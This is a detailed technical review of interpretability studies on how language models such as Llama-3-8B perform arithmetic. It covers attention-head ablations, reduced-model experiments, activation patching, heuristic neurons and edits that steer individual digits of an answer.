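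In that test, knocking out the ten most important heads cut accuracy by 69%, while knocking out random heads changed it by no more than about 2%. The score on a humanities test fell only from 42.9% to 42.6%, so general language ability seems to have survived. But the damage extended to other uses of numbers. Given "The war lasted 5 years from 1723 to 172", the intact model continued with 8 and the damaged one with 3.

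Six of the ten heads that mattered most for simple sums were also among the top ten for GSM8K, a set of school word problems. The other four heads in the GSM8K top ten attend mainly to words, and removing them reduced accuracy by 26% on GSM8K but by only 2% on simple sums.

As a practical test, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned only the 32 top-ranked heads on mathematical problems. Accuracy on GSM8K rose from 14.6% to 27.4%, compared with 24.6% when they trained the whole model, and general knowledge scores didn't fall. They also tried training the top 8, 16, 48 and 64 heads but didn't report a run with 32 random heads, so the gain may come as much from training few parameters as from training these particular ones.

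A different ablation also showed that few heads matter much, but the heads it identified were more specialised. Yu and Ananiadou (2024), in *Interpreting Arithmetic Mechanism in Large Language Models through Comparative Neuron Analysis*, set the parameters of each LLaMA-7B head to zero in turn. This reduced accuracy by at most 2 percentage points for 976 of the 1,024 heads, and by 10 or more for only three. Removing head 17.22 reduced accuracy on two-digit addition from 96.8% to 42.9%, but on division only from 51.4% to 48.2%. Removing head 14.19 reduced division accuracy to 13.8% but barely affected addition.

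Yu and Ananiadou conclude that these heads store memorised one-digit arithmetic. Their results would look much the same if each head instead fetched operands for certain operations, because ablating it would leave the later MLPs without those operands. Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, found largely the same heads for all four operations. The two studies used different generations of LLaMA and different ablations, so they don't directly contradict each other.

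### What goes into the MLPs and what comes out

Zhang and colleagues also tried to follow the numbers through the MLPs of LLaMA2-7B. The model's output matrix has one vector for each token in the vocabulary. They measured the cosine similarity between each MLP's input and the vectors for the two operands. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when their directions are unrelated.

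The similarity to both operands was close to zero up to layer 12. It rose sharply between layers 12 and 17, where most of the important heads are, and then gradually declined. Each MLP's contribution was measured by subtracting its input from its output and comparing the difference with the vector for the correct answer. From layer 17 onwards, similarity to the correct answer rose, while similarity to other numbers fell. LLaMA2-13B and Mistral-7B showed the same rise and fall, with turning points at layer 18 of 40 and layer 20 of 32, respectively.

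For "4 + 3 =", the study found that the MLPs' highest-ranked number was 3 at layer 17, 4 at layer 19, 6 at layer 20, 1 at layer 21, and then 7 at layers 22, 23, 25 and 27. The neighbouring numbers 6 and 8 also ranked highly at layer 23 before fading. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the model first gets close to the answer and then settles on the exact number. They also compare the sequence to a computer's binary addition, but a single sum seems too little evidence for that comparison.

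These similarities are correlations, so both halves of the pattern need some caution. An operand can be present at the final token without contributing to the answer. Merin (2026), in *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, changed single tokens in word problems and found that every change left a readable trace at the final token, even when the token was a colour word in an irrelevant sentence. The causal evidence for the operands in LLaMA2-7B comes from the knockouts.

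An MLP can likewise give the right answer a high logit without being necessary for it. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) describes a layer 31 MLP that gives the correct total of three numbers an average logit of 15.67, the highest of any single MLP in the model. The same MLP gives the individual operands about 15 and the sums of two of them about 14.5, and the model can answer correctly without it. A late MLP in LLaMA2-7B whose output resembles "7" after "4 + 3 =" might also be unnecessary, so the order in which numbers appear across that model's layers is weaker evidence of a calculation than the patching results from GPT-J.

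## In how few layers do the operands reach the final token?

Stolfo and colleagues found attention effects at the final token in about eight of GPT-J's 28 layers. To find out how few layers are enough, Mamidanna and colleagues removed as much communication between tokens as they could while the model still answered correctly. They found that when Llama-3-8B adds three numbers, the final token has to attend to the other tokens in only two of the model's 32 layers.

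The main prompts look like "42 + 20 + 15 = ", with operands from 0 to 100 and whole-number answers below 1,000. Each prompt ends in a space, so the final token is that space, not the equals sign. Llama-3-8B answers 99.4% of these prompts correctly.

The reduced model, called the All-for-One subgraph, splits the layers into three stretches. In the first, no token receives information about the numbers in other tokens. In the second, the final token receives information from the others, and in the third, computation continues at the final token without further input from them.

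### Making the tokens wait

Ordinary mean ablation at "20" would lose the 20 itself, because the second operand varies among the averaged prompts. Context-aware mean ablation averages only over prompts that have the same token in the same place:

replacement state at position t = average of m(x′, t, L) over prompts x′ drawn from P(x | x_t)

Here x_t is the token at position t, L is the number of waiting layers, and m(x′, t, L) is the residual stream at position t after the first L layers have processed prompt x′. P(x | x_t) is the distribution of prompts with x_t at position t. In these experiments, those prompts share their operators but have random operands.

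For "20" in "42 + 20 + 15 = ", with 15 waiting layers, the procedure is:

1. Write many prompts that begin with a random number followed by "+ 20". What comes after "20" makes no difference, because "20" can't attend to later tokens.
2. Run each prompt through layers 0 to 14 and record the state at "20".
3. Average these states, and feed the average into layer 15 in place of the real state at "20".

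The average still contains the number 20 and its position as the second number in a sum, because all the prompts share these, but it contains no information about 42. At the final token, all three operands vary, so the average there contains only what additions of three numbers have in common.

"Waiting" is a slightly misleading word for this. The tokens in the averaged runs do attend to each other, and the average keeps whatever doesn't depend on the particular operands. Mamidanna and colleagues also tried four alternatives that keep less of this context:

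- feeding each token's original embedding straight into layer 15
- averaging over prompts made of random tokens instead of sums
- letting each token attend only to itself and the start-of-text marker
- running each token through the early layers as a prompt of its own

The reduced model failed on all the sums with every one of these alternatives. So the early layers seem to pass something between tokens, perhaps each number's place in the expression, but they don't have to pass the numbers themselves. But some of the alternatives also give the later layers states unlike any they normally receive, which weakens the evidence from these failures.

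### Restricting who reads from whom

The second method, attention-based peeking, controls which positions a token can read from in a chosen layer. An attention head computes a score for each position it could read and converts the scores into attention weights. Setting a score to minus infinity makes its weight zero, so the head reads nothing from that position. After the waiting period, each token in the reduced model can attend only to itself and the start marker, except that the final token can also attend to all the others in the layers set aside for reading.

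The researchers then found the smallest working version in three steps:

1. They lengthened the wait and left all later layers unmodified. Faithfulness, here the share of the full model's correct answers that the reduced model also gets right, stayed high with up to 15 waiting layers and collapsed at 16.
2. They kept the wait at 15 layers and stopped every token except the final one from reading other tokens afterwards. This cost nothing.
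3. They shortened the final token's reading period, starting from the last layer. Two layers were enough, and one was not.

The resulting model has 15 waiting layers, 0 to 14, and its final token reads the other tokens in layers 15 and 16. Its faithfulness on A + B + C is 0.995. The paper gives the number of waiting layers as 14 in one place, but the setting is 15, the only number consistent with reading that starts at layer 15.

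Mamidanna and colleagues also tried other combinations of waiting and reading periods. None worked if the wait included layer 15 or the reading period left out layer 16. Starting the reading period at layer 6 or earlier made performance worse, although it gave the final token more chances to read. The mask cuts the other tokens off from each other, so it also removes the general context that averaging would have preserved.

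### One head for each operand

Layers 15 and 16 have 64 attention heads in total. To see which ones matter, the researchers removed them one at a time, always choosing the head whose removal did the least damage. They did this in the reduced model and again in the full model, where all other layers worked normally. The table gives accuracy on A + B + C. "Head 15.13" means head 13 of layer 15 (L15H13 in the paper).

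| Heads left in layers 15 and 16 | Reduced model | Full model |
|---|---|---|
| Five: 15.3, 15.13, 15.31, 16.1, 16.21 | 95.5% | 98.8% |
| Four: without 15.31 | 93.0% | 90.6% |
| Three: also without 16.1 | 64.5% | 54.8% |
| Two: also without 15.13 | 8.5% | 6.6% |

From the final token, head 16.21 attends mostly to the first operand, head 15.13 to the second and head 15.3 to the third. With only these three heads, the reduced model gets nearly two-thirds of the sums right. Removing 15.13 lowers accuracy to 8.5%, and because the procedure always removes the least damaging head, removing either of the other two would have left accuracy no higher. The reduced model therefore needs all three heads, as we would expect if each one brings in a different operand.

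For A + B − C, the reduced model needs eight heads to reach 95.0%, including the same three and head 16.1. The attention patterns show where these heads read but not what they write. But the state at "42" contains no other operand, so a head that reads mostly from there can move little except 42 or something the model computed from 42 alone.

### Why three operands are a better test than two

When the reduced model answers "42 + 20 + 15 = ", only the final token ever has access to both 42 and 20. Up to layer 14, the state at "20" is an average over many different first operands, and from layer 15 on, "20" can attend only to itself and the start marker. The model therefore can't add 42 and 20 at the token "20" and send 62 to the final token to be added to 15, which would resemble the relay between tokens in two-step factual recall. It still loses only 0.5% of its correct answers.

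*Memory or Reasoning?* (2025) comes to a similar view for expressions that mix operations. It reports that models parse the whole expression and then gather the information at the last token, without working step by step from one token to the next. But it also reports that for some expressions, the final result depends on intermediate results that form at the last token. So the model may well compute 62 at some point. The result for A + B + C is evidence against computing 62 at an earlier position, but not against adding in two steps.

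Mamidanna and colleagues suggest that training may explain why, though they haven't tested this. A model learns to predict the next token at every position, so the state at "20" may have little capacity left for a partial sum that is useful only at a later token.

### Does the full model work this way too?

The reduced model's success proves that Llama-3-8B can do without a partial sum at "20", but the full model might also add 42 and 20 there and either leave the result unused or keep it as a backup. Chen and colleagues' two GPT-2 circuits, which each completed the same sentences but shared few connections, show that a model can contain more than one sufficient route.

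Removing heads from the full model gives the best evidence that it relies on the same route. Its five most important heads for A + B + C are the same as the reduced model's, and when only three heads remain, it still needs the one that reads the first operand. If the final token received the sum 62 from the position of "20", it would have no obvious need to read the position of "42".

In another test, the researchers blocked the final token's attention to the other tokens in the full model, one layer at a time. Blocking it in layer 15 caused a large drop on every task, and blocking it in layer 16 did so on all but two. The full model therefore needs this attention in both layers, but the test doesn't show whether the final token is receiving operands or partial sums.

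Blocking layer 13 also hurt performance on A − B + C and A − B − C. Yet the reduced model waits through layer 13 and still has a faithfulness of 0.995 on A − B − C, so the full model depends on a step that the reduced model doesn't have to perform. Mamidanna and colleagues leave this discrepancy to future work. One possible explanation is that layer 13 fetches the operators. The averages keep the operators, because every prompt in an average has the same ones, but a blocked final token doesn't receive them.

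### Other operations and other models

The same layout (a 15-layer wait, then reading in layers 15 and 16) works less well on some other tasks. Each cell shows the full model's accuracy, followed by the reduced version's faithfulness.

| Task | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| A + B + C | 99.4%, 0.995 | 99.8%, 0.995 |
| A + B − C | 93.2%, 0.944 | 95.6%, 0.974 |
| A − B + C | 29.6%, 0.312 | 97.7%, 0.967 |
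| A − B − C | 74.8%, 0.995 | 95.6%, 0.983 |
| A + B | 96.2%, 0.854 | 95.3%, 0.771 |
| A − B | 89.9%, 0.987 | 51.8%, 0.889 |
| A × B | 93.7%, 0.710 | 73.7%, 0.503 |
| A ÷ B | 96.6%, 0.887 | 81.4%, 0.779 |

The one very low score is for A − B + C in Llama-3-8B, a task that the full model also mostly gets wrong. Mamidanna and colleagues suspect the model has no consistent way of solving it. Llama-3.1-8B, which does solve it, keeps nearly all its performance in the reduced form.

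Multiplication is a clearer exception. Llama-3-8B gets 93.7% of the products right, but its reduced version gets 29% of those wrong. The reduced version of Llama-3.1-8B gets about half of the full model's correct products wrong. The full model must therefore need something the reduction removes to get some products right. That could be earlier reading, later reading or work at the operand tokens, and the scores alone don't show which.

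Oddly, faithfulness is lower for A + B than for A + B + C, possibly because the two-operand prompts have no spaces and end directly in "=". Faithfulness was 1.000 when the researchers asked for the same sums in words, with prompts such as "The sum of 42 and 20 is ", and when they asked direct questions about a sum or a difference. But it fell to 0.005 for addition problems about John's and Jane's cookies and to 0.001 for lines of Python code that print a sum, although the full model got over 99% of both right. The researchers conclude that the model needs further components to interpret the text or code in such prompts.

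In Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J, the operands start moving to the final token at an earlier layer, and the transfer takes more layers. Mamidanna and colleagues tested these models only on problems with two operands, because neither does well with three.

| Model | Final token reads in | Relative depth | A + B | A − B | A × B | A ÷ B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Layers 15 and 16 | 0.47 to 0.50 | 0.854 | 0.987 | 0.710 | 0.887 |
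| Pythia-6.9B | Layers 9 to 15 | 0.28 to 0.47 | 0.620 | 0.551 | 0.780 | 0.490 |
| GPT-J | Layers 9 to 16 | 0.32 to 0.57 | 0.647 | 0.506 | 0.794 | 0.440 |

The scores for Pythia and GPT-J leave out the many prompts that the full models get wrong. Pythia answers 58.4% of the additions correctly, and the reduced version still gets 62% of those right, or about 36% of all additions. Pythia's high multiplication scores cover only the 13.1% of products that the full model gets right, and those may be the easy ones, such as multiplying by 1 or 10.

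In both older models, performance also declines gradually as the wait gets longer or the reading period gets shorter, whereas in Llama-3-8B it drops sharply. GPT-J's reading period overlaps with most of the layers where Stolfo and colleagues found attention effects. The two-layer result therefore applies to the Llama-3 models and not to transformers in general. Even in those models, the exact count holds best for addition and subtraction in a few simple formats.

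### A second way to find the boundary

*Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3* (Yan, 2026) located the end of the reading period in the same Llama-3-8B model with different methods. The prompts were sums of two numbers, such as "Calculate: 226+68 = ", with totals between 200 and 999. The model got about 99% of them right.

The first method is activation patching on the residual stream. It uses two prompts that have different sums and that the model answers correctly. After a given layer, Yan replaced either the second prompt's state at the final token or its states at all the other tokens with those from the first prompt. The patch counted as a success only if the model then gave exactly the first prompt's sum.

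The results switch abruptly between layers 16 and 17 (Yan counts layers from 1). Up to layer 16, overwriting the other tokens transfers the sum in about 99% of cases, and overwriting the final token never does. From layer 17 on, overwriting the final token always transfers the sum, and overwriting the others almost never does.

In the second method, Yan set the output of every attention layer to zero at all positions, from a chosen layer to the end of the model. The paper's text and its results table differ by one layer. According to the text, removing attention from layer 17 onwards leaves accuracy essentially unchanged. In the table, this reduces accuracy to almost zero, while removing attention from layer 18 onwards keeps at least 99.9% of the correct answers.

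Inconsistent layer numbering might explain this. Yan's main text numbers the layers from 1 to 32, but the appendix describes the same experiments with ranges that end at 31, as if the first layer were 0. If the text's 17 counts from 0 and the table's from 1, then in both, the last attention layer the model needs is layer 16 in this reference's numbering.

The patching result also favours the table. Overwriting the other tokens after Yan's layer 16 still changes the sum, so attention after that layer must still give the final token information that the sum depends on. The model therefore still needs attention from layer 17 on.

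### Do the two studies agree?

The table compares the main tests, counting all layers from 0. It converts Yan's layer numbers assuming they start at 1, as the main text states.

| Test in Llama-3-8B | Where | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yan: overwrite all tokens but the last | After layer 15 | Transfers the sum in about 99% of cases |
| Yan: overwrite all tokens but the last | After layer 16 | Almost never transfers it |
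| Yan: remove all attention | Layers 16 to 31 | Accuracy close to 0 |
| Yan: remove all attention | Layers 17 to 31 | Accuracy at least 99.9% |
| Mamidanna and colleagues: final token stops reading the others | From layer 17 | Faithfulness 0.995 on A + B + C |
| Mamidanna and colleagues: tokens wait | Through layer 15 | Faithfulness collapses on A + B + C |
| Mamidanna and colleagues: block the final token's reading in one layer | Layer 15 | Large drop on every task |

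They agree that after layer 16, halfway through the model, the final token has the information it needs from the other positions. Yan's result is slightly stronger because the experiment also removes the final token's attention to itself and to the start marker.

Yan's results and those of Mamidanna and colleagues disagree about layer 15. Suppose the prompt is 42 + 20 + 15, and after layer 15 we overwrite the states of all tokens except the final one with their states from 11 + 30 + 8. If heads 15.13 and 15.3 have already moved 20 and 15 to the final token, only the first operand can still change, and the answer should be near 11 + 20 + 15 = 46, which is neither prompt's sum. In Yan's experiment the whole sum changes about 99% of the time, so neither operand can have been fixed at the final token by then. Yet Mamidanna and colleagues find that the model fails without the information the final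 token receives in layer 15.

Yan's switch falls between two neighbouring layers, so only one attention layer can be doing the decisive reading. Mamidanna and colleagues find that A + B + C needs two, with different operands arriving in each. A mistake in layer numbering wouldn't resolve this difference.

The tasks may explain part of the difference, since Yan's prompts have only two operands. Perhaps layer 16 fetches both numbers in a two-operand sum, and layer 15 supplies something common to all additions. Yan's patch couldn't reveal this, because both of its prompts are additions in the same format. But blocking the reading in layer 15 would remove what that layer supplies and cause the drop that Mamidanna and colleagues saw on A + B. This can't explain the result for A + B + C, because averaging through layer 15 would preserve anything common to all the additions, and the model still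 fails.

The switch may also be less abrupt than it looks. Yan's table gives a single approximate score for all the layers up to the boundary, and the appendix locates the crossover only approximately, near layer 16. A lower score at the boundary itself would be consistent with operands arriving over two layers. Overwriting one operand token at a time after layer 15, on both kinds of prompt, would show whether they do.

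### Has the model added the numbers by then?

Yan calls the switch the "result-writing boundary", but the two tests show only when the information reaches the final token, not whether it consists of the operands or their sum. If the final token held only 226 and 68, copying its state into another prompt would still make the model answer 294, because the later MLPs would add the copied numbers. Overwriting all the other tokens at once also doesn't reveal whether they hold the operands or a finished sum.

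The addition seems to happen after the reading period. Using the logit lens, Mamidanna and colleagues can't read the right answer until around layer 24. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator* describes a general addition module in layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B, which is after the reading period whether layers are numbered from 0 or from 1.

### Changing one digit of the answer

Yan's last experiment offers better evidence that the final token comes to hold the result. Yan looks for a direction in the residual stream that represents a single digit of the sum. To find the direction for a tens digit of 5, for example, Yan averages the final token's state over many sums with that tens digit, subtracts the average over sums with other tens digits, and scales the difference to length 1. Both averages use sums with the same hundreds digit.

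To turn 423 into 453, Yan then edits the state at the final token after a chosen layer:

new state = old state − β × (direction for tens digit 2) + α × (direction for tens digit 5)

The numbers α and β set the strength of the edit. Yan chooses them on a small set of examples and keeps them fixed for the rest. The remaining layers run normally, and the edit succeeds only if the model outputs exactly 453. The edits work when Yan learns the directions from sums with the same hundreds digit as the one being edited.

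This is more informative than copying a whole state. Many pairs of operands give a sum with a tens digit of 5, so averaging over them should blur the individual operands and leave mostly what depends on the sum. If the model still held only 226 and 68, it is hard to see how such a direction could change one digit of the answer without changing the other two.

However, the directions depend on the rest of the number. A tens-digit direction learned from sums in the 400s mostly fails on sums in the 700s. Yan saw the same dependence in directions for the total of the operands' ones digits, which ranges from 0 to 18. Yan's contexts differed in the tens digit of the sum before any carry. The cosine similarity between matching directions from different contexts was 0.94 after layer 16 but only 0.41 after layer 27.

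Yan then looked for a rotation that would map one context's directions onto another's. The best rotation raised the similarity to 0.99 or more in all these layers. Most of the edits worked again with the rotated directions, but random rotations and rotations fitted to the wrong context didn't restore them.

The recovery is to be expected, because Yan fits each rotation using the directions already learned in the context where the edit will take place. The rotated directions have a similarity of 0.99 to those learned directions, so they should work about as well. The fit itself is more informative, because it means that the directions for different digits keep nearly the same arrangement relative to each other when the whole set rotates with the context.

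Directions learned from the "Calculate:" prompt worked about as well on two of three other wordings, but markedly worse on the third. The limitations Yan lists include testing only one model, only addition and only single-token answers. In layers 23 to 25, well after the operands have arrived, a comparison of small and large digit changes found that directions learned in another context failed more often as the change grew. Rotated directions worked nearly as well as those learned in the right context.

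## Do the late MLPs answer with a bag of heuristics?

After layer 16 of Llama-3-8B, the final token has the operands, and the remaining MLPs must turn them into an answer. Nikankin and colleagues examined single neurons in these MLPs and concluded that the model combines many simple rules, a "bag of heuristics". Each rule makes a group of answers more likely, such as all those from 150 to 180. They found that the model doesn't follow a single procedure, such as column subtraction, or look up memorised sums.

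Nikankin and colleagues published the study at ICLR 2025, a machine-learning conference. It covers all four basic operators, with operands from 0 to 300 and division rounded down to a whole number. Each prompt contains only the arithmetic problem, without the two solved examples that Stolfo and colleagues put before each question. The search is therefore less likely to pick up components that only read the examples. For each operator, the researchers used 100 prompts to find the circuit and another 100 to test it, all of them prompts the model answered correctly.

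### The circuit

Activation patching gave a map much like the one for GPT-J. The first MLP matters at the operand and operator tokens, the MLPs in the second half of the model matter at the final token, and only a few attention heads matter. A circuit of all the MLPs and those heads has an average faithfulness of 0.96, on the scale based on the correct answer's logit.

| Operator | Attention heads in the circuit | Faithfulness |
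|---|---|---|
| + | 6 | 0.97 |
| − | 6 | 0.98 |
| × | 20 | 0.90 |
| ÷ | 6 | 0.96 |

Three heads appear in all four circuits. From the final token, head 2.2 attends to the operator, head 15.13 to the second operand and head 16.21 to the first. Using a different method, Mamidanna and colleagues also found that heads 15.13 and 16.21 read the second and first operands. Their reduced model worked without head 2.2, presumably because their averages already contained the operator.

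Nikankin and colleagues also checked whether these heads carry anything besides the token they read. They blocked that token's attention to earlier tokens, so "68", for example, could no longer receive anything from "226". The circuit worked as well as before, so head 15.13 doesn't need to pick up a result already computed at "68".

The lists of heads may also help explain two odd results from Mamidanna and colleagues. A model that can read the operands only in layers 15 and 16 scored poorly on multiplication, which fits with the multiplication circuit having heads in layers 2 to 22, five of them after layer 16. Blocking layer 13 hurt the full model on two of the expressions with a minus sign, and the subtraction circuit includes two layer-13 heads that the addition circuit lacks.

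The first MLP seems to add basic facts about each number before any head copies it. One of its neurons is active for numbers near 17 or 170, another for numbers above 100, and a third for numbers ending in 8. About 1% of the neurons in this MLP are enough for high faithfulness.

### How a neuron raises an answer

As in GPT-2 small, the MLP's output is a sum over neurons of each neuron's activation on the prompt multiplied by its fixed output vector. We can treat the activation as a detector for some pattern in the operands, and use the logit lens to see which numbers' logits the output vector raises.

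Neuron 12439 of layer 24 (24.12439 for short) is highly active on subtractions with results between 150 and 180, and it raises the logits of those results. On "226 - 68 =" it helps 158, but it helps 157 and 168 as well. The model needs other neurons to separate these candidates. The pushes in this example are invented:

| Active neuron raises | 148 | 157 | 158 | 168 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers from 150 to 180 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
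| Numbers ending in 8 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Numbers with tens digit 5 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Total added to the logit | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.1 |

None of the three neurons singles out 158, but their sum does. The sum puts 158 ahead of 168 by only 0.4, which would make 158 about one and a half times as probable as 168. Ten such groups of neurons would raise the lead to 4 and make 158 about 55 times as probable.

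Nikankin and colleagues call a neuron a direct heuristic if it responds to both operands and makes the matching answers more likely. An indirect heuristic responds to one operand, and its output vector often holds information for later layers instead of making particular answers more likely. The table gives some of their examples from Llama-3-8B.

| Neuron | Operation | Active when | Numbers it raises most |
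|---|---|---|---|
| 31.9208 | + | The result is between 240 and 270 | 254, 255, 253, 256 |
| 30.9988 | × | An operand, and so the result, is divisible by 13 | 585, 936, 546, 637 |
| 30.8806 | − | The operands are equal | 0, 000, 006, 002 |
| 16.10226 | + | The first operand is between 0 and 50 | 922, 169, 322, 258 |

The first three neurons promote answers that fit the pattern they detect. Neuron 16.10226 is an indirect heuristic. It detects a small first operand, but the numbers it promotes most have no obvious connection with that pattern.

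Indirect heuristics only make sense if later neurons use their output, though the study describes the heuristics as an unordered combination. The appendix shows 16 classified neurons, four per operator. The five that match only rules about operands are all in layer 16 or 17, and ten of the other eleven are in layer 21 or later. This is a small sample, but it suggests that the MLPs first compute features of the operands and then features of the result.

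### Matching neurons to rules

Most neurons in the late MLPs hardly matter. The circuit keeps high faithfulness with only the 200 neurons per layer that have the largest effects, about 1.5% of the total. Over 16 layers, that makes 3,200 neurons for each operator.

The researchers chose a separate set of neurons for each operator and describe roughly 45% of each set as unique. They seem to have divided the number of neurons two operators share by the number that appear in at least one of their two sets, which gives 54% on average, and counted the rest as unique. By that measure, two sets of 3,200 neurons share about 2,240, or 70% of each set, so the operators overlap more than the 45% figure suggests.

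After looking at plots of the neurons' activity, the researchers defined five kinds of rule:

- Range: an operand or the result lies in an interval, such as 150 to 180.
- Modulo: an operand or the result leaves a certain remainder, such as 2 when divided by 5.
- Digit pattern: an operand or the result has certain digits in certain places, such as a 1 in the hundreds and a 2 in the ones.
- Identical operands: the two numbers are the same.
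- Multiple results: the answer is one of two to four unrelated numbers, such as 1, 2, 7 and 8. This rule applies only to division.

A program then compared every important neuron with every rule. For the rule "the result is between 150 and 180", it works like this:

1. Record the neuron's activation on all subtractions in the range studied. There are 45,451 with operands up to 300 and no negative result.
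2. Multiply each activation by the amount the neuron's output vector raises the correct answer to that subtraction. The program skips this step for indirect heuristics.
3. Count the subtractions that fit the rule. There are 4,216.
4. Take the 4,216 subtractions with the highest values from step 2.
5. Work out what share of these fit the rule. If the share is at least 0.6, the neuron matches.

By this test, 91% of the 3,200 neurons match at least one rule, and many match several. The remaining 9% have activity patterns that the researchers couldn't interpret.

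The 0.6 threshold is a compromise between letting in false matches and missing true ones, both of which the researchers estimated by hand. But it is much stricter for some rules than for others. A neuron unrelated to the 150-to-180 rule would score about 0.09, because only 9% of subtractions fit that rule. For the rule "the first operand is even", an unrelated neuron would score about 0.50, so a mild preference for even numbers would be enough for a match. The 91% would be easier to interpret alongside the share of the same neurons that match when their activations are shuffled.

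The labels can also be imprecise. Neuron 29.1647 matches "the result is divisible by 8" for subtraction, but the ten numbers it raises most, such as 192, 384 and 288, are all multiples of 16. Neuron 31.9208 matches two overlapping ranges, 240 to 270 and 250 to 300, but its top ten numbers are 250 to 259. The program tests only a grid of possible ranges, so its labels often approximate what a neuron detects.

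### Removing the rules

A label could fit a neuron's activity well even if the model didn't use the neuron that way. To test this, Nikankin and colleagues set all the neurons that matched a rule to zero, then measured accuracy on 100 prompts that fit the rule and 100 that didn't. The model had originally answered all 200 correctly.

Accuracy fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on the fitting prompts, and by less on the others. According to the researchers, the model still answered most of the fitting prompts correctly because some neurons stay inactive on prompts that fit their rule, and because each prompt fits several rules, so other neurons still make the right answer more likely.

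In their second experiment, they chose which neurons to remove based on the prompt. For a prompt such as "226 - 68 =", they listed the rules that fit the operands and the result, like "the first operand is even", and removed the neurons that best matched those rules. For comparison, they removed the same number of neurons that matched only other rules. Removing the neurons that fit the prompt hurt performance far more in both Llama-3-8B and Llama-3-70B.

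This comparison is strict because the control neurons also matter for arithmetic. The researchers used the labels to predict which neurons each sum depends on, so the result would be hard to explain if the labels were arbitrary.

However, neurons in a more orderly procedure would pass the same tests. Suppose a model computes the hundreds, tens and ones separately. Removing the neurons that write a final 8 would cause errors in sums that end in 8 and leave most others correct. So the removals support the labels, but they don't show whether the neurons form a loose collection of rules or belong to an organised method.

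### Which sums go wrong

Llama-3-8B makes mistakes on all four operations. Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 correct answers with 50 wrong ones to see whether the heuristics could account for the mistakes.

The paper attributes the model's errors to weak support for the correct answer, not a lack of rules. The sums the model got wrong had more matching neurons on average than the ones it got right. But all the heuristic neurons together raised the correct answer's logit slightly more for the sums it got right.

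This explanation is plausible but not very informative. If the model answers 168 instead of 158, 168 has the higher logit, and we need to know why. The researchers measured how much the neurons raised the right answer's logit, but the outcome also depends on how much they raised the wrong one's. With only 50 prompts in each group, a slight difference is also weak evidence.

### The other three models

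The main findings also held for Llama-3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. In each, a few heads move the operands and operator to the final token, and a small share of the late MLP neurons is enough for the circuit to work. The table gives the late layers studied and each model's accuracy.

| Model | Late MLPs | Relative depth of the first | + | − | × | ÷ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 16 to 31 | 0.50 | 97% | 96% | 84% | 92% |
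| Llama-3-70B | 39 to 79 | 0.49 | 97% | 99% | 99% | 73% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 14 to 31 | 0.44 | 30% | 4% | 27% | 75% |
| GPT-J | 17 to 27 | 0.61 | 23% | 9% | 46% | 64% |

The range for each model starts at the first layer where a linear probe can read the correct answer from the final token's state.

Pythia and GPT-J get most of these problems wrong except in division, where the correct answer is 0 for half of the problems. Because the circuits come only from problems the models answered correctly, Pythia's subtraction circuit describes how the model solves about 4% of the problems. GPT-J does much better on smaller numbers, getting 80.5% of additions right with operands below 100 in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*.

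Removing the neurons that fit a prompt did more damage than removing others in all four models, but the effect was weaker in Pythia and GPT-J than in the two Llama models. Nikankin and colleagues suggest that Llama-3-70B has a more developed bag of heuristics because it is larger and its training is more modern.

### Do the heuristics replace something earlier?

A model could use one method of arithmetic early in training and switch to another later. Nikankin and colleagues could look for such a switch in Pythia because its developers released checkpoints from many points in its training. They studied the final model, at step 143,000, and earlier checkpoints at intervals of 10,000 steps, back to step 23,000, the earliest one they found to be good at arithmetic.

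The final heuristic neurons appeared gradually. At each stage, the neurons that already had their final roles accounted for an average of 79% of the heuristic neurons' total contribution to performance. Some other heuristics appeared and later disappeared, but they contributed less.

The researchers then repeated the removal experiment on each version, with 50 correctly answered prompts per operator. Removing 25 fitting neurons per layer reduced accuracy to almost zero at every stage, while removing random heuristic neurons reduced it much less. On their project page, Nikankin and colleagues say this makes a separate algorithm-based mechanism unlikely.

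The experiment is evidence against a backup method that works without these neurons, because such a method would have kept accuracy above zero. It doesn't rule out an algorithm that uses the same neurons. It also can't show how the model solved its first few sums before step 23,000, when it might have temporarily used a different method.

### Steering the answer

Removing neurons can make a model answer incorrectly, but it doesn't control which wrong answer the model gives. Du, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Manipulation of Arithmetic Neurons*, tried to change a chosen digit of the result, for example to make Llama-3-8B answer "120+16=" with 137 instead of 136. This should be possible if the neurons stand for properties of the result.

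Setting to zero the 320 neurons with the largest effects on addition in layers 16 to 31 reduced accuracy from 92.0% to 0.3%. The original circuit had ten times as many neurons. Setting 320 random neurons to zero left accuracy at about 92%.

The original matching method labelled only 66 of these 320 neurons, which suggests that many important neurons aren't clean detectors for one digit. This doesn't directly contradict the earlier 91%, because Du and colleagues used only rules about single digits of the result. A neuron that detects even results, or results from 150 to 180, might match none of these rules.

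Du and colleagues therefore trained a linear classifier to predict each digit of the result from the activations of all 320 neurons together. It was right more than 90% of the time. They used its weights to rank the neurons by their importance for each digit, and then edited the model in two steps:

1. To remove a final 6, set the 50 top-ranked neurons for that digit to zero.
2. To add a final 7, set the 50 top-ranked neurons for that digit to their average activations on sums that end in 7.

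The edit changed the ones digit as intended in 81.4% of cases and the tens digit in 68.1%, but the hundreds digit in only 39.0%, even with 100 neurons. The researchers could also correct 213 of the 388 sums that the model had got wrong in the ones place, but they had to know the right digit to choose the edit, so this isn't a way to improve the model's arithmetic.

The neurons near the top of the ranking responded more distinctly to their digit. Du and colleagues measured this with a signal-to-noise ratio, which compares a neuron's average activation for its digit with its average for the others, relative to how much the activations vary. But choosing neurons by this ratio alone worked less well than choosing them with the classifier.

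Whether a change succeeds depends strongly on how far apart the old and new final digits are when the ten digits are arranged in a circle, with 9 next to 0. If each final digit had its own independent rule, there would be no obvious reason for some changes to be harder than others. The table rearranges the results for two of the target digits.

| Steps apart on the circle | Changing the last digit to 4 | Changing the last digit to 9 |
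|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.1% from 3, 84.4% from 5 | 95.3% from 8, 93.4% from 0 |
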